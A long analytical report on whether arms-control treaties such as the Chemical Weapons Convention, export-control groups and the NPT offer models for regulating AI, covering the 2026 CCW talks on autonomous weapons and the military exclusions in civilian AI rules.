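CBW Events argues that the Biological Weapons Convention deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. It probably deserves some, since few governments would now admit to wanting such weapons. But armies also found them slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops. A ban without inspections is harder to sustain when armies want the technology, as they do with AI.

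### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles the same dual-use problem better because it defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any poison counts if someone intends to use it as a weapon, so chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal in a bomb. The convention also lists particular chemicals, which inspectors can use as a starting point.

Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must report it through its government, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague can inspect any site that makes more than 200 tonnes. Its inspectors follow rules on protecting trade secrets, and governments must pass laws that make companies cooperate. The chemical industry helped to design the system and supported it, partly because trusted proof of compliance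 made trade easier.

The OPCW confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon under international supervision. The treaty has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, yet OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto to end a UN investigation. Any party may also demand a sudden inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has done so in almost three decades, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

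### Export-control groups

Some governments try to keep weapons technology from spreading by agreeing on what their companies may sell. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which began in 1987 and has 35 members, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, with 42 members, covers conventional weapons and a long list of dual-use goods, from machine tools to electronics.

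Neither the MTCR nor the Wassenaar Arrangement is a treaty. Members put the control lists into national law and can prosecute companies that export without a licence, but if a government grants licences too generously, the other members can only complain. In 2020 the United States unilaterally decided to treat many large, slow drones as if they were in a less restricted MTCR category, so that American companies could sell them more easily. China belongs to neither group. Russia belongs to both, and because Wassenaar works by consensus, it has been able to hold up additions to the list by objecting to them since the invasion of Ukraine. Several members have responded by coordinating their own controls on items such as advanced chip-making equipment.

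The Wassenaar Arrangement's attempt to control hacking tools shows how difficult it is to control software. In 2013 members added products for creating or operating "intrusion software" to the control lists. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools they used to find flaws and to warn one another, and in 2017 members added exemptions. The lists also generally exclude software that is already public, which is sensible because requiring a licence cannot undo its release.

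The United States faced the same limits with AI. In January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted models that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

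Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so it doesn't need to be amended when technology changes.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but researchers have found formal weapons review procedures in probably only about twenty. Others may review weapons without saying so, since states do not have to publish their reviews. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Many states that buy all their weapons abroad may assume that the seller has reviewed them.

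AI is hard to review under this procedure for two reasons. Lawyers disagree on whether software that only proposes targets counts as a means or method of warfare, so a system like Maven could escape review in some countries even though it influences thousands of strikes. A review also assesses a weapon as it was when tested, so if the supplier retrains the model a month later, the lawyers' approval is based on a version that has since been replaced.

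### The regimes compared

| Regime | Clear definition? | Visible or countable? | Inspectorate? | Reach over companies | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Yes, by material and weight | Mostly, at declared sites | IAEA, but voluntary for five states | Strong, through safeguards | Report to the Security Council, possible sanctions |
| New START (expired) | Yes, by warhead, missile and bomber | Yes | The two sides inspected each other | None | Suspension or withdrawal by the other side |
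| Biological Weapons Convention | By purpose only | Rarely | None | Through national law | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | By purpose, plus lists | Large plants, yes | OPCW | Strong, through declared sites | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN |
| Wassenaar and the MTCR | Yes, by technical lists | Goods yes, software hardly | None | Strong, through export licences | Prosecution of companies, no penalty for states |
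| Article 36 reviews | Broad: any new weapon or method | Reviews are mostly secret | None | Only through the military buyer | No set penalty |

*How weapons regimes answer five practical questions.*

The weapons control regimes with inspectors all cover things that can be physically inspected. Politics also played a part, since states could have given the Biological Weapons Convention an inspectorate and chose not to. But negotiations were easier where a violation would leave physical evidence, such as missing metal or an oversized chemical plant.

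### AI models under the same questions

Legislators usually define advanced AI by the number of calculations used to train it. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company's records can show whether a model has crossed such a threshold, but the threshold soon goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would then fall below the European threshold with the same abilities. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed far less, so inspectors have used the same figure, 8 kg, for decades.

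Counting models is even harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The IAEA can detect a theft of plutonium through bookkeeping because the plant ends up with less than it should have. If a spy copies a model, or a company secretly gives it to an army, the developer still has the original, so stocktaking won't reveal the transfer.

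Biology is closer to software than uranium is, because anyone with a sample of bacteria can grow more. But biological agents are dangerous in themselves and most people have no use for them, whereas frontier models are civilian products that hundreds of millions of people use. A treaty could define prohibited AI by its purpose, as with chemicals, allowing ordinary uses and prohibiting a few, but states would first have to agree on which military purposes to prohibit. They have discussed this for autonomous weapons within the CCW since 2014. Nobody has seriously proposed banning military AI altogether, and the leading armed forces would refuse.

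Software updates also complicate inspection. A missile launcher will probably be much the same machine a year after it is inspected, but a software update could remove the step in which a person approves each of a drone's attacks without changing the hardware. An autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can therefore look identical, and the owner can switch from one to the other after the inspectors leave or when a war begins. The same problem arises when a defence ministry connects a chatbot to a targeting database.

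No international body inspects frontier models, and the METR staff working inside Anthropic are there at the company's invitation. Companies own most frontier models, and a treaty modelled on New START, which covered only state arsenals, would not apply to those. No treaty limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a developer may release it.

### What chips have in common with uranium

The methods used in existing weapons treaties are better suited to the hardware behind AI. Advanced chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Most come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are easy to see from space.

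Training a large AI model takes so many chips that inspectors could, in principle, ignore small computer rooms and watch the big ones, much as the OPCW ignores laboratories that make small amounts of phosgene. One Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy roughly 32,000 H100s for 90 days, while a secret site with 1,000 of them would need nearly eight years.

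But this "significant quantity" of chips keeps shrinking. If better methods cut the necessary computing by two-thirds each year, then in three years about 1,200 H100s could do the same job in 90 days, and newer chips would reduce the number further. Treaty negotiators would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

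Uranium also differs from chips because it ends up inside the bomb, so whoever controls the material controls the weapon. A finished AI model can leave the data centre that trained it and run elsewhere on far fewer chips. Controlling hardware can slow the making of new models and limit how many copies run at once, but it cannot recall a model that has already spread. Counting chips also does not show whether they are being used to forecast the weather or train a cyberweapon. Inspectors would need a way to check what the chips are computing, which is the aim of several proposals for data centres.

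### Rules that already apply

The laws of war apply to armed forces whatever software they use. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The verification rule is relevant to the strike on the school in Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. The United States has not ratified the protocol that contains this rule, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What counts as "feasible" is open to dispute, because a commander may argue that there was no time to check.

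Enforcement is weak, and the major powers seem content to keep it that way. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. In the Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that this pushback against international courts was the most interesting part of the declaration.

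The biological and chemical bans also cover weapons made with the help of AI. The biological convention applies to agents whatever their origin or method of production, including viruses designed by a computer. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that a drug-discovery model had generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours after they set it to select for toxicity instead of against it. The molecules included the nerve agent VX. The chemical convention would also apply to any of the unknown molecules if someone made it as a weapon, even though it is not on the convention's lists.

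The biological and chemical weapons conventions both require governments to prohibit private persons from making these weapons, so a terrorist who used a chatbot to culture a pathogen would be committing a crime almost everywhere. But the bans apply only to the weapons and to people who knowingly help to make them. They set no rules for how AI companies test models before release, and OPCW inspectors visit factories but do not inspect servers. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures under the biological convention must cover AI-enabled threats, but any such measure would need the consent of every government taking part in the negotiations.

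Rules about a particular use of AI may be easier to agree on than rules about AI itself. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. None could easily check the others' command systems, but the commitment would need less checking because each government has a selfish reason to keep software from launching its missiles.

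### How far the nuclear analogy goes

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The nuclear regime is a relevant precedent for reasons beyond the shared fear of catastrophe. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Governments built the regime during the Cold War, when they distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. It controls a scarce input, sends inspectors into commercial plants and lets companies run profitable civilian businesses. Several states cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet it still seems to have been worth having, so the prospect of cheating is not enough reason to dismiss an AI treaty.

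It is uncertain how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) itself limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The weapons are expensive, and many countries that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection instead. AI developers expect to make money from each improvement, so an AI treaty would have to work against commercial incentives that hardly existed for nuclear weapons.

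Nuclear negotiators could also let states that renounced nuclear weapons keep the right to nuclear power, a bargain with no obvious equivalent in AI. Nuclear power and weapons are technically separable because most reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Nobody has found a similar dividing line for a general-purpose model, whose ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

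The analogy with nuclear treaties is weakest for the states leading the AI race. The NPT was designed to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it exempted those that already had them. An AI treaty modelled on it would restrain France, India and Brazil while leaving the United States and China free to continue. Those two would need something closer to New START, which set limits between rivals with roughly comparable programmes but lapsed because the parties could not agree on a replacement. New START also did nothing to make each warhead safer to store or handle. Much of the danger in an AI race comes from systems that their developers do not fully control, so a cap on numbers would leave out the tests and safeguards that each system needs.

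The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model than the NPT for inspecting companies. It applies the same rules to every party, protects trade secrets, and separates legal from illegal uses of substances that industry needs. However, its inspectors must still be able to find the chemical plants.

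## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only military use of AI that governments have spent years trying to regulate by treaty. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. About 100 were willing, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the unwillingness of the United States and Russia was enough to stop the others.

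### How the convention works

The CCW's main text deals mostly with procedure, and the restrictions are in five protocols. According to *Disarmament and non-proliferation*, from the Swiss Mission in Geneva, these cover weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join.

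A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States and Russia could therefore have let other states write one and stayed out. They may have opposed it anyway because allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations that use banned weapons, and states outside the protocol would face more criticism for using them.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons last adopted a protocol in 2003, mainly on clearing unexploded munitions. They last banned a weapon outright in 1995, with the protocol on blinding lasers. Supporters of a new treaty like this precedent because states acted before any army had used such lasers widely. But few commanders would now say they could do without autonomous drones as easily as armies could do without blinding lasers.

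### From the first meetings to the text of September 2026

In 2013 a UN expert on unlawful killings called for a moratorium on lethal robots, campaigners launched the coalition Stop Killer Robots, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the subject. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles from the group, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

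Progress then slowed. At the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference in 2021, Switzerland (2021) said on behalf of several states that how the experts' work had ended that year "disappointed us deeply". In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

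The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text as the talks went on. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in March the draft covered weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. This definition includes a warship's automatic gun and a drone that patrols an area and attacks any radar it finds, but not a missile that steers itself towards a ship an officer has chosen.

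Many states prefer a two-tier approach over a complete ban, partly because navies rely on such guns. This approach would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, for example by restricting what they may attack, for how long and over how large an area.

States disagree about what belongs in the first tier. The narrowest version would ban only weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, whose use is already illegal. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. A ban on targeting people would change the law most, because it would apply even to a drone that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The ICRC objects to such a drone on practical grounds and on the moral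 ground that a machine would decide from sensor data whether someone dies.

The experts also argued over how much control people must keep. Many supporters of a treaty ask for "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers the term "human judgment", which the Pentagon uses in Directive 3000.09. For example, an officer might send a drone to search 50 square kilometres for enemy radars for two hours. The officer has used judgment in launching it, but does not control any particular attack unless someone can call the drone back.

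The rolling text combined both ideas in the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which each side could read in its own way. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye put its reading on record, saying that references to control and judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control of a weapon.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, describes the report as heavily watered down. The campaign group WILPF reported that Belgium had warned the experts earlier in the year against a "consensus spree", in which delegates delete every paragraph that someone dislikes.

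### How much support a treaty has

Estimates of support vary with the question. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty and only about a dozen against. At the November conference, the campaign found 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The campaign has an interest in high numbers, but its count for the conference amounts to about three-quarters of the CCW's parties.

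The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but no state can veto them.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

*Votes on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The First Committee handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly.*

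The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the last two. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined it in voting no in 2026. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so some of the 163 states may want only voluntary guidelines.

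### The arguments over new rules

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The laws of war already forbid the use of systems that cannot be used without striking civilians indiscriminately. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, with each state controlling its own weapons. It has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and Israel takes a similar view. According to Jurist, Russia adds that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

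This is a good argument against a treaty that would ban only what is already illegal. It is less convincing on human control, because existing law does not settle how precisely or how long before an attack a person must choose the target. One army could have an officer confirm each target while another released drones over a whole district for a day, and both could claim to follow the law.

India has said that a binding treaty would be premature while states still disagree on what an autonomous weapon is, and it voted against the 2023 resolution. A treaty with a poor definition could ban useful missile defences or fail to cover the weapons that armies build next. But states usually settle definitions during negotiations, and they had already been discussing this one for twelve years.

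China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if, among other things, nobody can stop them once they are launched, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to do more than people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would probably give up nothing by accepting this ban.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were written on the assumption that a person would choose each target. The ICRC points out in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know exactly who or what they will hit. This makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If a drone destroys a school, its commander may not have known that it would pick that building, and its engineers did not intend it to.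 A court might then find that no individual had committed a crime.

The state would still be responsible for the attack, as the experts confirmed in a 2022 report summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. But the prospect of the state paying compensation years later does little to deter a careless commander. New rules could require commanders to understand a weapon's likely effects and to limit where and for how long it operates. A court could then check whether a commander had met those specific requirements.

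### The November 2026 conference

Supporters of negotiations brought two plans to the Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week.

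The conference lost time on its first day, 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, which include the European Union. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting the EU speak.

Delegates then worked on the mandate in closed sessions. The most detailed account comes from Løvold's newsletter, which relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

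| Time | What the draft told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "protocol" |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
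| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

*How the draft mandate changed, according to Løvold.*

By 2:00 the text no longer promised a binding treaty, which had been the supporters' main demand. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The talks on a stronger mandate ended just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

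In a vote, the supporters would not have needed to make concessions, because they had a majority from the start. Under the consensus rule, they had to keep making them until the last opponent agreed. They could also have blocked the weak text, but the experts' mandate was about to expire, and without a new one the talks would have lapsed, which would have suited Russia better than the supporters. Although the consensus rule gives every state the same veto, it is most useful to a state that is content for nothing to happen.

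Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject a mandate without a clear outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work (NPR, 2026, *Killer robots*).

The draft final document gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, Jurist reports, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement that *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Switzerland has a point, because the experts must now write a whole instrument, not just "elements" of one. But states have left open whether it will be binding, as they did in 2023,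 and any one of them can still prevent it.

It is hard to tell how much the United States contributed to the outcome. It had opposed a binding treaty before the conference, and Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But because Russia rejected even the weaker drafts, the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked them alone.

### Treaties without the major powers

Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did on landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to only modest restrictions on mines. Canada then invited willing states to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, without giving any state a veto, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997.

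The landmine treaty has achieved a great deal even though the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined it. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that used to make mines have stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013, but have since risen, largely because of new wars.

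Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. The resulting treaty of 2008 has about 110 parties, which have destroyed all the stocks they declared, almost 1.5 million munitions. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions within the CCW. Supporters of the full ban did not need the protocol because they already had a stronger treaty, and they used the consensus rule to block it.

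The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have both proved fragile when a member feels threatened by a country that hasn't joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals have since taken effect. Al-Monitor attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine, where Russia has laid huge numbers of mines, announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

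A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would immediately require its neighbours to give up weapons that Russia could keep developing. Autonomous drones probably matter more to these neighbours' defence plans than mines did in 1997. Such a treaty would therefore do little to slow an arms race among the countries leading it.

A treaty without the major powers could still restrain arms companies in the countries that joined. France and Germany were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). If Germany accepted a ban, a company such as Helsing could no longer make the banned weapons there, even for export. But supporting talks that include the major powers does not commit France or Germany to a treaty without those powers.

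The General Assembly offers a third route. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. States could do the same with a text on autonomous weapons in 2028, if the experts have written one worth adopting by then. The vote would open the treaty for signature but would not oblige any state to join.

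### What a treaty would leave out

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only a small part of military AI. Decision-support systems such as Maven fall outside the definition in the rolling text, which applies only to weapons that attack without human intervention. Such a treaty would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the target, as far as the public record shows.

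Strict rules on autonomous weapons could make hasty use of decision-support systems more attractive. An army that cannot legally let a drone choose its own targets might assign an officer to approve each one in a few seconds. Negotiators could prevent this by defining what counts as human intervention, for instance by requiring the officer to have enough time and information to reject a target. Türkiye's statement in September suggests that some governments would resist such detail.

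A protocol to the CCW would also not cover general-purpose models, because it would restrict weapons and how armed forces use them, not how companies train, test or release a model that the forces later buy. In the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drones, for example, whether a swarm counts as an autonomous weapon would depend on what the drones do with their instructions, and OpenAI's part of the work might be legal either way.

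A treaty could still change what AI companies agree to in their contracts. If the United States ratified a ban on certain autonomous weapons, a clause allowing any lawful use would no longer cover those weapons, and companies would not have to insist on their own limits. Ratification would require the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate.

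## How AI rules are divided between civilian and military forums

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deals only with weapons, while most other bodies that write international rules on AI exclude armed forces. Companies can sell the same general-purpose model to civilian and military customers, but different rules apply to each use.

### One model under four sets of rules

If a company sells a chatbot in the European Union, the EU's AI Act applies in full and binds the company directly. If the underlying model is above the Act's computing threshold, the company must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so.

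An EU country's army then buys a version adapted to summarise intercepted messages for its intelligence staff. The Act does not cover this use. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both modified and unmodified systems, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as the army.

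The company must still follow the Act for its civilian customers. But the army's use falls outside the Act even if the army buys the ordinary chatbot, according to recital 24 of the Act's preamble, which the German consultancy DATUREX quotes. The company must tell the regulator if the chatbot causes a serious accident in a hospital, but it probably has no such duty if the same model invents an intercepted message and an officer believes it.

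Recital 24 also gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence is subject to public international law, "the more appropriate legal framework" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). The second reason is fair for conduct in war, which the laws of war governed long before the EU existed. But international law has nothing like the Act's requirements for testing a general-purpose model, so the army's version loses one set of safety rules without coming under another. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added one, but left the military exclusion unchanged.

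The AI Act excludes national security but covers public security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the two are hard to tell apart. A police force that uses an AI model to find burglars must comply with the Act, while a spy agency that uses the same model to find foreign agents is exempt. A counter-terrorism unit that works with both could argue that it is covered or that it is exempt.

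The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a separate treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it in September 2024. Article 3 of the convention, published by the Council of Europe (2024), limits its scope in three ways:

- Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect "its national security interests", provided that they are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions.
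- Paragraph 3 leaves out research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Paragraph 4 reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

A government may therefore choose to apply the convention to its spy agencies, but the convention does not cover defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers every type of entity. The convention is fairly loose even for the civilian chatbot, because each government decides whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures".

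In the third step, the army connects the model to software that proposes targets. The laws of war now govern each attack, and some countries would carry out an Article 36 review of the whole system. If an officer approves every target, the draft rules on autonomous weapons would not apply. Nobody outside the defence ministry has a legal right to ask how the developer tested the model.

Finally, EU countries require the company to get a licence to export the targeting system, because their common military list includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence. Officials consider who the buyer is and whether it might use the system to violate the laws of war, but they do not test whether the model is reliable. The ordinary chatbot usually needs no licence, with exceptions such as sales to military buyers in countries under an arms embargo. A foreign army can therefore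 often adapt a civilian model itself, as researchers linked to the PLA did with Llama.

The most detailed safety rules apply to an AI model while it answers customers' questions, but they stop applying once it influences whom an army attacks.

### The forums

The same line runs through the international bodies that discuss AI.

| Forum | Members | Subject | Legal force | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
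| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Non-military AI | Reports without recommendations | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Non-military AI | Discussion only | Next session in May 2027 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Mostly civilian AI | Voluntary declarations | Fourth summit in New Delhi, February 2026 |
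| G7 and OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | Mostly civilian AI | Voluntary principles and company reports | Reporting since 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that join | Human rights and civilian AI | Binding on its parties | Open for signature since 2024 |
| China's proposed organisation | Open question in the proposal | AI cooperation and development | Open question in the proposal | Proposed in July 2025 |
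| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | 85 states attended in 2026 | Military AI | Voluntary declarations | Third summit in February 2026 |
| Political Declaration | Almost 60 states by late 2024, led by the United States | Military AI | Voluntary | No binding successor |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | All UN members | Military AI only | Recommendations | Resolutions in 2024 and 2025 |
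| CCW | 128 parties | Autonomous weapons | Binding protocols on other weapons | Drafting an instrument until 2028 |

*The main international forums on AI.*

The UN's two civilian bodies have the widest membership. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

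The panel and the Dialogue are both "limited to the non-military domain". Diplomats made this wording stricter as they revised the text, so the exclusion of armed forces was deliberate. In the UN General Assembly's second revised draft, the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement. In the third, the Assembly stated that the resolution did not "touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. In the final version, it extended the limit to everything the two bodies do.

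The panel's first report covered seven fields, from AI science to child safety, and warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. Participants had little common ground on human rights or the basic principles of governance, and they said very little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. The most promising shared theme was access to AI for poorer countries.

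The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must first get governments to agree on priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That agreement will inform a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

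The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Later hosts gave more attention to investment and economic development. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has fewer members and a narrower task. Companies report on how they follow a voluntary code, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects the reports.

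China wants a larger role for the UN and a new organisation of its own. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, and that it might be based there. According to Just Security, this is part of an effort to present China as a champion of multilateralism, in contrast to American export controls. Whatever China's motives, poorer countries may want what the organisation would offer.

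### The military summits lose the major powers

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the three summits held so far.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
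| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 within three weeks, later 45 | No | No |

*Support for the REAIM summits' final texts, none of which is legally binding.*

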